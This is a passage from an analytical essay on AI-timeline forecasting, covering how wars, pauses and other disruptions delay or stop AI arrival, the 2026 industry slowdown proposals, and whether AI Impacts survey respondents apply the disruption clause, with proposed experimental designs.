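L is the delay in AI's arrival, which can differ from the length of the disruption. Ten years of research at half speed would delay AI by about five years. A war could delay AI by more or less time than it lasted, depending on how much it damaged or boosted computing. If several disruptions are likely before the deadline, simulating them is easier than extending the formula.

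### Mixing delays and permanent stops

If a share q of disruptions stop AI for good and the rest delay it by L years, the integral should be multiplied by 1 − q. With q at 20%, the 20-year chance in the example is 59.6%. Delays of different lengths each get their own integral, weighted by how common they are. If 20% of disruptions stop AI, 50% delay it by ten years and 30% delay it by three, the 20-year chance is 60.3%. In the very long run, only the share that stops AI matters. A 20% share limits the chance to 96.7%, compared with 83.3% if every disruption were permanent.

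Whether a disruption ends AI research or only delays it matters most for frequent events. Two world wars since 1900 imply a hazard of 1.6% a year. If every such war ended AI research, the 2023 AI Impacts survey's 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 would fall to 42%. If each delayed HLMI by five years instead, only arrivals due between 2042 and 2047 could miss the deadline. The survey's probability of HLMI rises by about nine points in that period, and the chance of a war by then is about 29%, so the forecast would fall by just under three points, to about 47%.

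### A forecast built from derailments

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimated the delays directly. They were forecasting AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that is in use on a large scale. For each of five threats, they gave the chance that it would not push this AI past a deadline:

| Threat | Chance of avoiding derailment by 2043 | By 2100 |
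|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 90% |
| AI systems causing or advising a slowdown | 90% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| All five, multiplied | 38% | 72% |

Most of these figures combine the chance of an event with the chance that it causes a long enough delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, mostly because of Taiwan. They gave such a war about a 75% chance of delaying AI past the deadline, which makes the chance of derailment by war 30%. For depressions, they assumed a 10% chance of one over 20 years and assumed that half of depressions would not cause such a delay. They also warn against dismissing rare events. A once-a-century event has about an 18% chance of happening within 20 years, and the chance that at least one of five different events like this happens in that time is about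 63%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a higher chance of avoiding derailment for 2100 (72%) than for 2043 (38%), even though there are 57 more years in which something could go wrong. They explain that AI could lose decades to a war, pandemic or depression and still arrive by 2100. If they had meant permanent stops, a 62% chance of derailment by 2043 would imply a hazard of 4.9% a year. At that rate, the chance of reaching 2100 without derailment would be 2%, not 72%.

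Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's overall estimate for 2043 is 0.4%, mainly because the probabilities of their five technical and manufacturing steps multiply to about 1% before derailments are included. Many forecasters now expect AI much earlier, so that part of the estimate is out of date. The derailment factors are still a useful example of the method, but the 70% for regulation doesn't apply to HLMI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AI to be in wide use, so a ban on using it would count as a derailment, whereas AI Impacts asked only when HLMI would be feasible.

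Critics object that the factors are correlated. If the conditions that keep the peace also make governments less likely to ban AI, the chance of avoiding both war and a ban is higher than the product of the two separate chances. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that each of their probabilities assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, so multiplying them doesn't require independence. For instance, they raised their estimate for war because they think progress toward AI would make war more likely. They suggest that readers who think several factors always go together keep the least likely one and set the others to 100%. Doing this for regulation and AI-caused slowdowns would raise the 38% to 42%.

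The reply is correct about the mathematics, but truly conditional probabilities are hard to give. One of the earlier steps is a massive increase in chip production. If that has happened, new factories would probably have opened in many countries, and a war over Taiwan would do less damage than today. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have accepted that they may have relied too much on where factories are now. Strict regulation would also slow research and manufacturing, so it is less likely to have happened if the research and manufacturing steps succeed on time.

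Another objection is that if the technical steps succeed by 2043 at all, they probably succeed only just in time, which leaves few years for anything to go wrong afterwards. The authors answer that they mean derailments that come before AI, in a world that was otherwise on course for it. Their calculation therefore multiplies the chance that AI would arrive by the deadline if nothing derailed it by the chance that nothing derails it, given that it was on course. This matches the delay formula, which in the earlier example gives 63.2% × 94.9% = 60.0%. The second factor is not S(t), because it leaves out disruptions that come too late or cause too little delay to matter.

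Critics also point out that the list contains only setbacks, although an arms race or an economic boom could make AI arrive sooner. This is a serious problem for a forecast built from scratch, but less so for correcting a survey, because respondents who followed the usual clause should already have accounted for such boosts.

These factors depend on when AI is expected to arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that if AI came by 2043, it would come near the end of the period, when even a short delay would push it past the deadline. They advise people who expect AI within five or ten years to use substantially lower probabilities of derailment.

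### The slowdowns of 2026

Deliberate slowdowns may or may not count as disruptions under the usual clause, but an unconditional forecast has to include them. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him giving better security and alignment as the main reasons and saying that no incident prompted the delay.

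L should probably be much shorter than six weeks, the natural first choice. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that modeling by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, gives a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but even double the figure would be less than a week.

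The difference is so large because Anthropic postponed one activity and continued its other research. Better methods developed during the wait can be used in the postponed training run. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as a reason not to block training. Amodei describes the six weeks as "very substantial", but he is comparing them with the few months that usually separate leading US companies. A pause can set a company back six weeks relative to its competitors while delaying the technology for the world by only days.

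Other measures can delay AI for longer than their stated length. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long the wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

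| Measure | Modeled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
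| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

A waiting period applies again to every new model, so the total delay can be longer than one wait. It isn't much longer because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The two sets of results are not independent evidence, since both rely on the AI Futures Project's modeling. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high, and assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

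A limit on pretraining itself would have a similar gap. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea as one measure among several, but repeat Pachocki's warning that it doesn't account for advances outside pretraining.

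None of these delays would noticeably change a forecast given to the nearest year, but a much larger intervention could. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project proposal to put off superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and spreading power across more companies and countries. It is very uncertain whether anything like that will happen. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," while Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible and thinks a slowdown of many years would probably need international agreement. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate the probability that governments or companies slow AI down and, separately, how long the delay would be if they did.

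### When fast progress makes disruption more likely

The case for slowing down is strongest when AI is advancing quickly, so the chance of a slowdown depends on the pace of progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the recent speed of AI progress as the first reason to slow it. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. They worried that automated research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

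In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence "without any slowdown interventions," which is in effect a disruption clause that covers only slowdowns. He then argues that such a short timeline calls for aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months. If enough people accept both the forecast and the advice, the forecast will help delay superintelligence beyond early 2028.

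Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of superintelligence within two years if nobody slows it down, and a 20% chance of a long pause that starts early enough to prevent this. If the two are independent, the unconditional chance of superintelligence within two years is 40%. Suppose instead that the pause has a 30% chance in futures where superintelligence is on course to arrive within two years and a 10% chance in the others. The overall chance of a pause is still 20%, but the unconditional chance of superintelligence falls to 35%.

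War may be linked to AI progress in a similar way. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a government might attack if it saw a rival about to gain a decisive economic and military advantage from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also estimated a higher risk of catastrophe if AI progress is rapid, although many of those catastrophes would come after HLMI.

A model with two equally likely worlds shows what the independence assumption does to a long-range forecast:

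| | Fast world | Slow world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard of AI | 10% | 2% | |
| Yearly hazard of a stopping disruption | 1% | 0.2% | |
| AI would arrive within 20 years if undisturbed | 86.5% | 33.0% | 59.7% |
| AI arrives within 20 years, before any disruption | 80.8% | 32.4% | 56.6% |

The correct unconditional forecast is 56.6%. An analyst who knew only the average F and the average S, and assumed independence, would get 57.1%. This is slightly too high because the assumption spreads the risk of disruption evenly over both worlds, when most of that risk is in the fast world, where a disruption prevents more early arrivals.

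The half-point error is small relative to the forecast but larger relative to the correction, since disruption should lower the forecast by 3.1 points and the analyst subtracts only 2.6. The error also grows with the risk of disruption. If disruption were ten times as likely in each world, the correct forecast would be 38.3% and the one that assumes independence would be 41.9%.

Disruption can also be linked to slow AI progress. A long economic slump, for example, could reduce funding for AI research for years and also make a wider collapse more likely. Swapping the two disruption hazards in the table represents this case. The correct forecast is then 57.7%, and the forecast that assumes independence is still 57.1%, which is too low. Both kinds of link probably exist, so it isn't obvious whether assuming independence makes the forecast too high or too low overall.

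A forecaster who can describe the worlds separately doesn't need to assume independence for the whole calculation. They can calculate I(t) for each world and average the results, weighted by how likely each world is. The hard part is finding forecasts of AI and of disruption that use the same scenarios.

In any scenario, the chance of disruption may also depend on how close HLMI is. A rival might attack, or a legislature might pass a permanent ban, only once HLMI looked a year or two away. Suppose that in one in ten cases where HLMI is about to arrive, its approach provokes a disruption that permanently prevents it. A 50% chance of HLMI by a deadline would then fall to 45%, whether the deadline was five years away or 50. By contrast, a constant 0.2% annual chance of disruption would lower a 50% chance of HLMI within five years by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The correction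 is therefore reliably small for short forecasts only if HLMI's approach doesn't provoke the disruption.

### Limits that don't depend on independence

For disruptions that stop AI progress, an analyst who knows F and S but not how they are linked can still bound the unconditional forecast. It is at most F(t), because these disruptions can only prevent arrivals.

The lower limit comes from a bound that holds for any time s up to t. Without a disruption, AI would have arrived by s in a share F(s) of futures, and a disruption has happened by s in a share 1 − S(s). Even if every one of those disruptions came before AI in a future where AI would have arrived by s, AI would still arrive by s in a share of at least F(s) − (1 − S(s)). AI that has arrived by s has also arrived by t, so the lower limit is the largest value of F(s) − (1 − S(s)) for any s up to t.

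Applied to the published points of the 2023 survey curve for HLMI, the limits are:

| Year | Disruption hazard | Lower limit | Forecast if independent | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2047 | 0.2% | 45.3% | 48.9% | 50% |
| 2047 | 1% | 28.7% | 44.8% | 50% |
| 2110 | 0.2% | 64.0% | 75.7% | 80% |
| 2110 | 1% | 28.7% | 62.0% | 80% |

In the last row, subtracting the 58.1% chance of disruption by 2110 from 80% gives 21.9%. The same calculation for 2047 gives 28.7%, so 28.7% is also the lower limit for 2110.

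The limits are never further apart than the probability of a disruption by the deadline, so they are close together when disruption is unlikely. With the panel-based hazards of 0.07% to 0.14% a year for a catastrophe before HLMI, the lower limit for 2047 is between 46.7% and 48.3%, so no link between AI and catastrophe could lower the survey's 50% by more than about three points. The lower limit will be too high if the hazard leaves out disruptions that AI progress causes.

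If the risk of disruption is 1% a year, the range for 2110 is 28.7% to 80%, which is too wide to be useful for planning. The extremes are also implausible. The probability would fall to the lower limit only if every disruption by 2047 happened in a future where HLMI was due by then but had not yet arrived, and it would reach the upper limit only if no disruption ever came before HLMI in a future where HLMI was due by the deadline.

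These limits take F to be the forecast with disruption removed. If respondents instead assumed no disruption by 2047, their 50% applies only to the undisrupted futures, which are 78.7% of all futures at a 1% hazard. HLMI arrives in half of those, so the unconditional chance is at least 39.3%. In the other 21.3%, HLMI could arrive before the disruption in anywhere from none to all of the futures, so the unconditional chance is at most 60.7%. On this reading, the shortcut F(t) × S(t) is the minimum for the unconditional forecast, though a poor estimate of it. The unconditional forecast could also be higher than the survey's figure if disruptions mostly happen in futures where HLMI comes early.

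A simpler lower limit applies to disruptions that only delay AI. If at most one occurs and it delays AI by L years, AI that would have arrived by t − L without it still arrives by t. The chance of arrival by t is therefore at least F(t − L), however disruption and progress are linked. With a five-year delay, the survey curve gives a chance of at least about 41% by 2047, even if a disruption is certain.

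## Whether respondents apply the clause

Converting a survey date into an unconditional forecast makes sense only if respondents left disruption out of their answers. If they overlooked the clause and allowed for wars and collapses, their dates are already unconditional, and correcting them would count disruption twice. If they overlooked the clause but never considered disruption, they would give the same dates as if they had followed it, so the correction still applies.

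### The gap between tasks and occupations

The closest thing to a test is the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where the HLMI questions had the clause and the FAOL questions did not. The 1,714 answers about HLMI gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the 774 answers about FAOL gave the same chance by 2116. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views about AI.

As worded, the two milestones are almost the same, because an occupation is made up of tasks. In the first round of the survey, in 2016, Grace and colleagues listed the question about occupations as one of several ways of asking about HLMI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the wording of the two 2016 questions as logically equivalent, but the gap also appears in the medians they report, which are 45 years for HLMI and 120 for occupations. In 2022 the dates were 2060 and 2164.

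Grace and colleagues say of the gap in their 2023 results that they "do not know what accounts for" it. They suggest that it could conceivably come from respondents expecting major disruption to science, since only the HLMI group had instructions to assume there would be none. But they also give several other possible explanations:

- The definitions differ, and the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. People may picture physical work when they think about automating occupations but not when they think about tasks.
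- The FAOL group first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Thinking through these examples may have changed their overall expectations.
- Some people may have taken FAOL to require that employers actually adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

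*The samplr package*, which reviews systematic errors in probability judgment, notes that people give lower probabilities when a question includes unlikely examples than when it includes likely ones. This finding from psychology fits the second explanation, because a respondent who has just named the hardest job to automate has an unlikely example in mind.

### How much disruption the gap would require

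The survey data can test the disruption explanation. Suppose the two groups agreed about AI, and the FAOL answers were lower only because that group allowed for disruptions that stop progress. The HLMI answers would then be the undisturbed arrival curve, F(t), and the FAOL answers would be the cumulative incidence, I(t). Together, the two curves would determine the hazard of disruption.

Adamczewski gives the mean answers from people who saw the fixed-years format:

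| Years from the survey | Mean chance of HLMI | Mean chance of FAOL | FAOL as a share of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.0% | 33% |
| 20 | 34.7% | 12.3% | 35% |

For the first ten years, disruption would have to prevent two-thirds of the arrivals. If arrivals are spread evenly over the decade and disruption has a constant hazard d, the share that comes before any disruption is:

(1 − e^(−10d)) / (10d)

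This has to equal 6.0 / 18.3, or 33%, which requires a d of about 0.29 a year.

The 20-year calculation has two parts. The HLMI answers put 18.3 points of probability in the first decade and 16.4 in the second, and arrivals in the second decade also depend on the first decade passing without a disruption, which has probability e^(−10d). The condition is:

12.3% = (1 − e^(−10d)) / (10d) × (18.3% + 16.4% × e^(−10d))

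The solution is about 0.14 a year. Assuming a constant hazard for AI instead of evenly spread arrivals gives almost the same results, 0.30 and 0.15.

Neither figure is believable. A hazard of 0.29 would mean a 94% chance that something ends AI research for good within ten years. At 0.14, the chance would be 75% within ten years and 94% within 20. The most suitable estimates for such catastrophes were between about 0.07% and 0.3% a year, so the gap would require a hazard at least 45 times the top of that range.

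The two figures are also inconsistent, though they come from the same people. If the hazard were 0.29, the FAOL group's 20-year answer should have been about 6%, but it was 12.3%. A hazard of 0.14 would imply a ten-year answer of about 10%, rather than the 6.0% they gave.

Letting the hazard vary over time doesn't solve this. The FAOL group gave arrival in the first decade 33% as much probability as the HLMI group did, and arrival in the second decade 38% as much (6.3 points compared with 16.4). If disruptions that stop progress were the only reason for the gap between the groups, that share could not rise, because the chance of having avoided disruption can only fall over time. The difference between 33% and 38% is small enough to be sampling error, so this is weaker evidence than the size of the hazards.

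Disruptions that only delay AI don't fit the answers either. If a single disruption delays AI by 30 years or less, any AI due within the first 20 years still arrives by year 50. The FAOL group's 50-year answer should then have been at least 34.7%, the HLMI group's figure for 20 years, but it was 24.7%. A delay of more than 30 years would affect the 10-year and 20-year answers in the same way as a permanent stop.

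At realistic hazards, the clause explains very little of the gap. A stopping hazard of 0.3% a year would lower the HLMI group's 20-year answer from 34.7% to 33.7%, which is one point of the 22.4-point gap between the groups. A hazard of 1% would account for about three points. In the earlier calculation, a 1% hazard moved the HLMI median from 2047 to about 2057, which leaves 59 years of the 69-year gap unexplained.

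The respondents' other answers show little sign that they were much gloomier than professional forecasters. In the fixed-probabilities format, anyone who saw more than a 10% chance of a permanent stop before FAOL could not reach 90% at any date and should have typed "never." For example, the median respondent gave FAOL a 50% chance of arriving within 70 years without disruption. Someone who agrees with that and puts the chance of a permanent stop at 0.3% a year should give FAOL only about a 77% chance of ever arriving.

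Very few people seem to have answered this way. The mean answer for a 90% chance of FAOL was about one million years. Grace and colleagues coded "never" as 100 million years, so if Adamczewski's averages include those answers, at most about 1% of the group typed "never". By the same reasoning, at most 0.5% of the HLMI group did. Some people may not have realized they could type a word in a box meant for numbers. The simpler explanation is that most respondents don't think about permanent catastrophes when they forecast AI, even without a clause telling them not to.

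None of this shows whether the HLMI group applied the clause. At realistic rates of disruption, applying it would have changed their average 20-year answer by about one percentage point or less, which is too small to detect by comparing two differently worded questions.

Adamczewski's combined curve pools answers given with and without the clause, as he notes in a footnote. He combines them because he found that people who cite the survey mostly quote the earlier date, which is for HLMI and comes from the question with the clause. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 results, seven reported at least one of the two milestones. Six of these gave only HLMI, and one gave both HLMI and FAOL.

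### A second comparison, with the opposite result

The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* also used two wordings. The main group of 289 researchers answered a question without a disruption clause, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. Another 49 people, who had taken the 2016 AI Impacts survey, answered the old HLMI question again, with the clause, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2076.

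The group with the clause gave a date 16 years later than the main group, although a clause that rules out disruption should make dates earlier. The most likely reason is that the two groups forecast different milestones. The main group forecast when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The group with the clause forecast HLMI, which is harder to reach because it covers every task.

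The smaller group's date was also unstable. In 2016 the same 49 people answered the same question, with the same clause, and their combined date was 2062. The change to 2076 was not statistically significant. If a group's date can move 14 years with no change in wording, an effect of a few years from the clause would be undetectable.

### Missing direct evidence

The obvious test is to randomly assign respondents to answer the same AI timeline question with or without the clause. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

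Interviews could also show how people read the clause. AI Impacts says it tested its questions by having people say what they thought the questions meant as they took the survey. For the 2023 round, it refined its new questions in interviews with computer science graduate students and others, but the HLMI question was not new. AI Impacts doesn't appear to have published how any of these people interpreted the clause. When Grace and colleagues discuss the gap between HLMI and FAOL, they draw on their experience of testing questions only to suggest other misreadings, such as confusing feasibility with adoption.

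Respondents' written explanations would be a third source. AI Impacts asks a random subset of people open-ended follow-up questions, but there seems to be no published count of how many HLMI respondents mentioned war or collapse. Such comments would need careful reading, because someone who followed the clause might still mention war, as in "2045, barring a war." An answer like "2060, because a war over Taiwan is likely" would be clear evidence that the respondent ignored the clause.

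Some respondents to the survey may have missed or misread instructions. One question asked how much AI progress would have been lost if an input such as funding had been halved. Grace and colleagues received many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and they suspect that people misunderstood the question. Like the disruption clause, it required respondents to suppose something and answer on that basis.

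Another hint comes from three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which AI Impacts assigned at random:

| What the question asked about | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

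Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second answer should not be higher than the first, but it was higher on both measures. Naming a specific route to disaster probably made disaster easier to imagine. A disruption clause could similarly backfire by reminding people of wars they would not otherwise have considered, prompting them to give later dates. That is speculation, but it means even the direction of the clause's effect is uncertain.

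Surveys about risk have shown much larger wording effects. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Katja Grace of AI Impacts knows of only one case of an effect this extreme. The survey result involves very small probabilities and a change of answer format, so it is no guide to the size of a clause's effect, but it does show that researchers can't assume a small change in a question won't affect the answers.

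### How well people handle conditions in general

Experiments on ordinary reasoning give some evidence that respondents apply the clause. *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model* tested what people mean when they judge the probability of a statement of the form "if p then q". The best predictor of their judgment was the probability they gave q supposing that p is true. The probability they gave to p and q both being true did not improve the prediction.

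A confused respondent could give the probability that both science continues undisturbed and HLMI arrives. That probability is F(t) × S(t), which is too low even for an unconditional forecast. The experiment suggests that this mistake is uncommon, but its participants judged sentences in which the condition was half of the content. In the AI surveys, the condition is the last of several instructions, and respondents then have to produce three numbers.

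People often give inconsistent probabilities to related events. In an experiment reported in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, 39 participants estimated the chance of one event, of another, and of both. The three estimates were inconsistent on 56% of trials. For instance, somebody who gives 70% to one event and 60% to the other has to give at least 30% to both happening. All 39 participants made at least one such error, and 27 of them made one on at least half of their trials. These were one-off events, as the arrival of HLMI would be, but the experiment tested combinations of events, not conditions.

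Conditional judgments have similar problems. Given the same evidence, the probabilities of a hypothesis and its opposite must add up to 100%. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* cites an earlier experiment in which people's estimates added up to only about 92% on average. It also discusses the "inverse fallacy," in which people confuse the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence with the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. Training improved the analysts' judgments, so at least some of these errors can be corrected, but AI survey respondents receive no training.

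Errors by individuals don't always distort a group's average. *The Bayesian Sampler* describes tests of a rule that the chance of A plus the chance of B should equal the chance of both plus the chance of at least one. People's estimates satisfied the rule when averaged across many events, but deviated from it in predictable ways for particular pairs. An AI survey covers only one pair, HLMI and disruption, so we can't rely on errors cancelling across many events.

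The closest evidence from forecasts about AI comes from a 2026 survey of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the American public on AI's economic effects. Participants forecast economic growth and other outcomes under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and without any scenario. The three scenarios were meant to cover every possibility, so to be consistent, a forecast without a scenario had to fall between the lowest and highest of the other three. The researchers pointed out inconsistent answers to the experts and invited them to revise, but did not contact the public. They then dropped the forecasts that still failed the check.

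| Group | People at the start | Dropped from the growth results | Dropped from the results on labor force participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 7% | 13% |
| AI experts | 52 | 10% | 10% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 8% | 11% |
| American public | 401 | 35% | 44% |

The AI experts most resemble the people AI Impacts surveys, and about one in ten of them remained inconsistent after a chance to revise their answers. AI Impacts' respondents get no such chance. The scenarios were several paragraphs long and central to the questions, so participants could hardly overlook them, but participants also had to give many more numbers. Revising and dropping answers barely changed the medians. For example, the economists' median growth forecast for 2030 with rapid progress went from 3.5% to 3.3%. A minority who mishandle a condition may therefore have little effect on a survey's headline result.

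Consistency is also a weak test, since a participant could ignore the scenarios, give the same growth forecast four times, and pass. Similarly, a respondent who thought disruption very unlikely could give the same HLMI date with and without a disruption clause and break no rule of probability.

Even experienced forecasters find conditional questions hard. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, how various events would change their estimates of AI risk. They call the tasks "unusually difficult", partly because the tasks involved conditional forecasts, low probabilities and long time horizons. Applying a disruption clause is less demanding, since it sets only one condition and the probabilities are rarely tiny. But most AI researchers have less practice at forecasting than those eight forecasters.

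### An experiment that would isolate the clause

A clean test would randomly assign respondents to three groups and give them all the same definition of HLMI and the same answer format. The first group would see the usual clause, the second would see no instruction about disruption, and the third would be asked to take every possible disruption into account, including war, economic collapse and bans on AI research.

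The third group is needed because the first two could match for opposite reasons. If they match and the third group gives lower probabilities, people leave disruption out by default and the clause is redundant. If the second group matches the third instead, people normally count disruption and the clause gets them to leave it out. If all three match, respondents either overlook the instructions or think disruption is too unlikely to matter.

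To separate those last two explanations, researchers could ask all respondents to estimate the probability of a disruption that would stop or delay AI, and to say what they were asked to assume in the HLMI question. Both questions have to come at the end of the survey, because asking them earlier would draw attention to the clause.

The fixed-years format suits this experiment best because the expected effect is easy to state in percentage points. The table shows how much lower the average answer should be in the third group than in the first if everyone follows their instructions and expects only stopping disruptions. The last column gives the group size needed for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

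| Question | Disruption hazard respondents have in mind | Expected difference (points) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 20 years | 0.3% | 1.0 | 14,000 |
| HLMI within 20 years | 1% | 3.2 | 1,400 |
| HLMI within 40 years | 0.3% | 2.7 | 2,600 |
| HLMI within 40 years | 1% | 8.3 | 280 |
| HLMI by 2110 | 0.3% | 6.2 | 500 |
| HLMI by 2110 | 1% | 18.0 | 60 |

The differences are based on the 2023 HLMI answers and, for 2110, the published curve. The group sizes are approximate because they depend on how much respondents disagree. In 2023, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75% for HLMI within 20 years and from 10% to 95% for HLMI within 40 years. These ranges suggest standard deviations of about 30 and 35 percentage points. The table also uses an assumed 35 points for 2110.

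Because respondents disagree this much, the experiment would need a large sample to detect an effect at short horizons. About 860 people answered the HLMI question in the fixed-years format in 2023, which would give fewer than 290 for each of three groups. That is barely enough to detect the effect of a 1% hazard on the 40-year answer, and far too few for 0.3%. Adding a question about 2110 would help more than recruiting extra people. The differences between groups would probably be smaller today, because respondents would probably give earlier dates than in 2023, leaving less time for disruption to come first.

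Asking each person both versions would require fewer respondents, because differences of opinion between people would cancel out. But anyone who sees both versions will notice the clause, so the experiment would measure how people respond when the condition is obvious, not whether they notice it in an ordinary survey. A compromise is to show each person one version first and the other later. Comparing the first answers of people who saw different versions gives the clean comparison, and the change in each person's answer shows how much difference they think the clause makes.

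Researchers could test much more cheaply whether respondents apply an assumption in this position at all, by giving a separate group a question that replaces the clause with a sentence such as "assume that all AI research stops for ten years, starting five years from now." Twenty years would then contain only ten years of research, so the average 20-year answer should fall from 34.7% to about the ten-year answer of 18.3%. About 50 people per group would be enough to detect a drop of that size. If the answers hardly changed, most respondents would be skipping the sentence, and there would be little reason to think that respondents read the usual clause more carefully.

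AI Impacts could add the clause to the FAOL question for a random half of its respondents. The definition and the earlier questions about occupations would stay the same, so comparing the two halves would show how much of the 69-year gap the clause explains. If the hazard calculation is right, the FAOL date would still be decades later than the HLMI date even with the clause. AI Impacts already assigns question variants at random, so the main drawback would be fewer answers comparable with earlier rounds.

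## Ways to ask and report that avoid the ambiguity

Survey designers can make respondents' assumptions clear by asking for an unconditional forecast directly, or by asking enough questions for an analyst to work out both the conditional and unconditional forecasts.

### Asking whether, then when

One option is to replace the disruption clause with a question in two parts: how likely is the event to happen before some distant date, and if it does happen, when? The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in this way in its panel's eighth survey (Wave 8), from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median year of 2050 if they do, come from this survey. On the same condition, the median expert gave 2039 for a 25% chance and 2065 for 75%. Multiplying each probability by 80% gives the unconditional forecast:

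| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the condition has an 80% chance of holding, the unconditional median is the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Drawing a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures gives about 2057, seven years after the conditional median. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance of holding, and their conditional median was 2047.

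These products are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose one expert gives a 95% chance of AGI before 2100 and an 80% chance that, if it comes, it comes by 2050. Another gives 80% and 30%, and a third gives 50% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the experts' own products are 76%, 24% and 25%, with a median of 25%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if the experts who were surest of AGI also expected it soonest. As with subtracting medians, the remedy is to do the calculation for each person first and then take the median.

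These figures need no catastrophe correction. The dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, not on science continuing undisrupted, and the 80% already allows for wars, bans and collapses. Applying a 1% disruption hazard would count the same disasters twice and cut the 40% chance by 2050 to about 35%.

Dividing each rise in the unconditional curve by S at the interval's midpoint, instead of multiplying, reverses the calculation and gives an estimate of the undisturbed arrival curve. The Forecasting Research Institute's Wave 9 survey implies a hazard of about 0.14% a year for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. If every such catastrophe stopped AI for good, removing them would raise the experts' 80% by 2100 to about 83%. Catastrophes on that scale would therefore explain only about three of the 20 points between the experts' forecast and certainty, and probably fewer, since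 the hazard includes catastrophes that AGI itself might cause. The two-part answers alone don't show how much of the rest comes from technical failure, smaller disruptions or disagreement about whether AGI exists.

That last possibility matters because the experts were forecasting a vote. Most panelists might not recognize AGI until years after it arrived, or might never agree on it. The definition leaves room for argument because it requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote in the institute's post sets a higher bar, describing AI that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.

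### Asking which comes first

A survey could also ask how likely each of three outcomes is by a given date: AI arrives, a disruption stops its development first, or neither happens. The probability of the first outcome is the unconditional forecast, and the probability of the second is the chance that disruption prevents AI.

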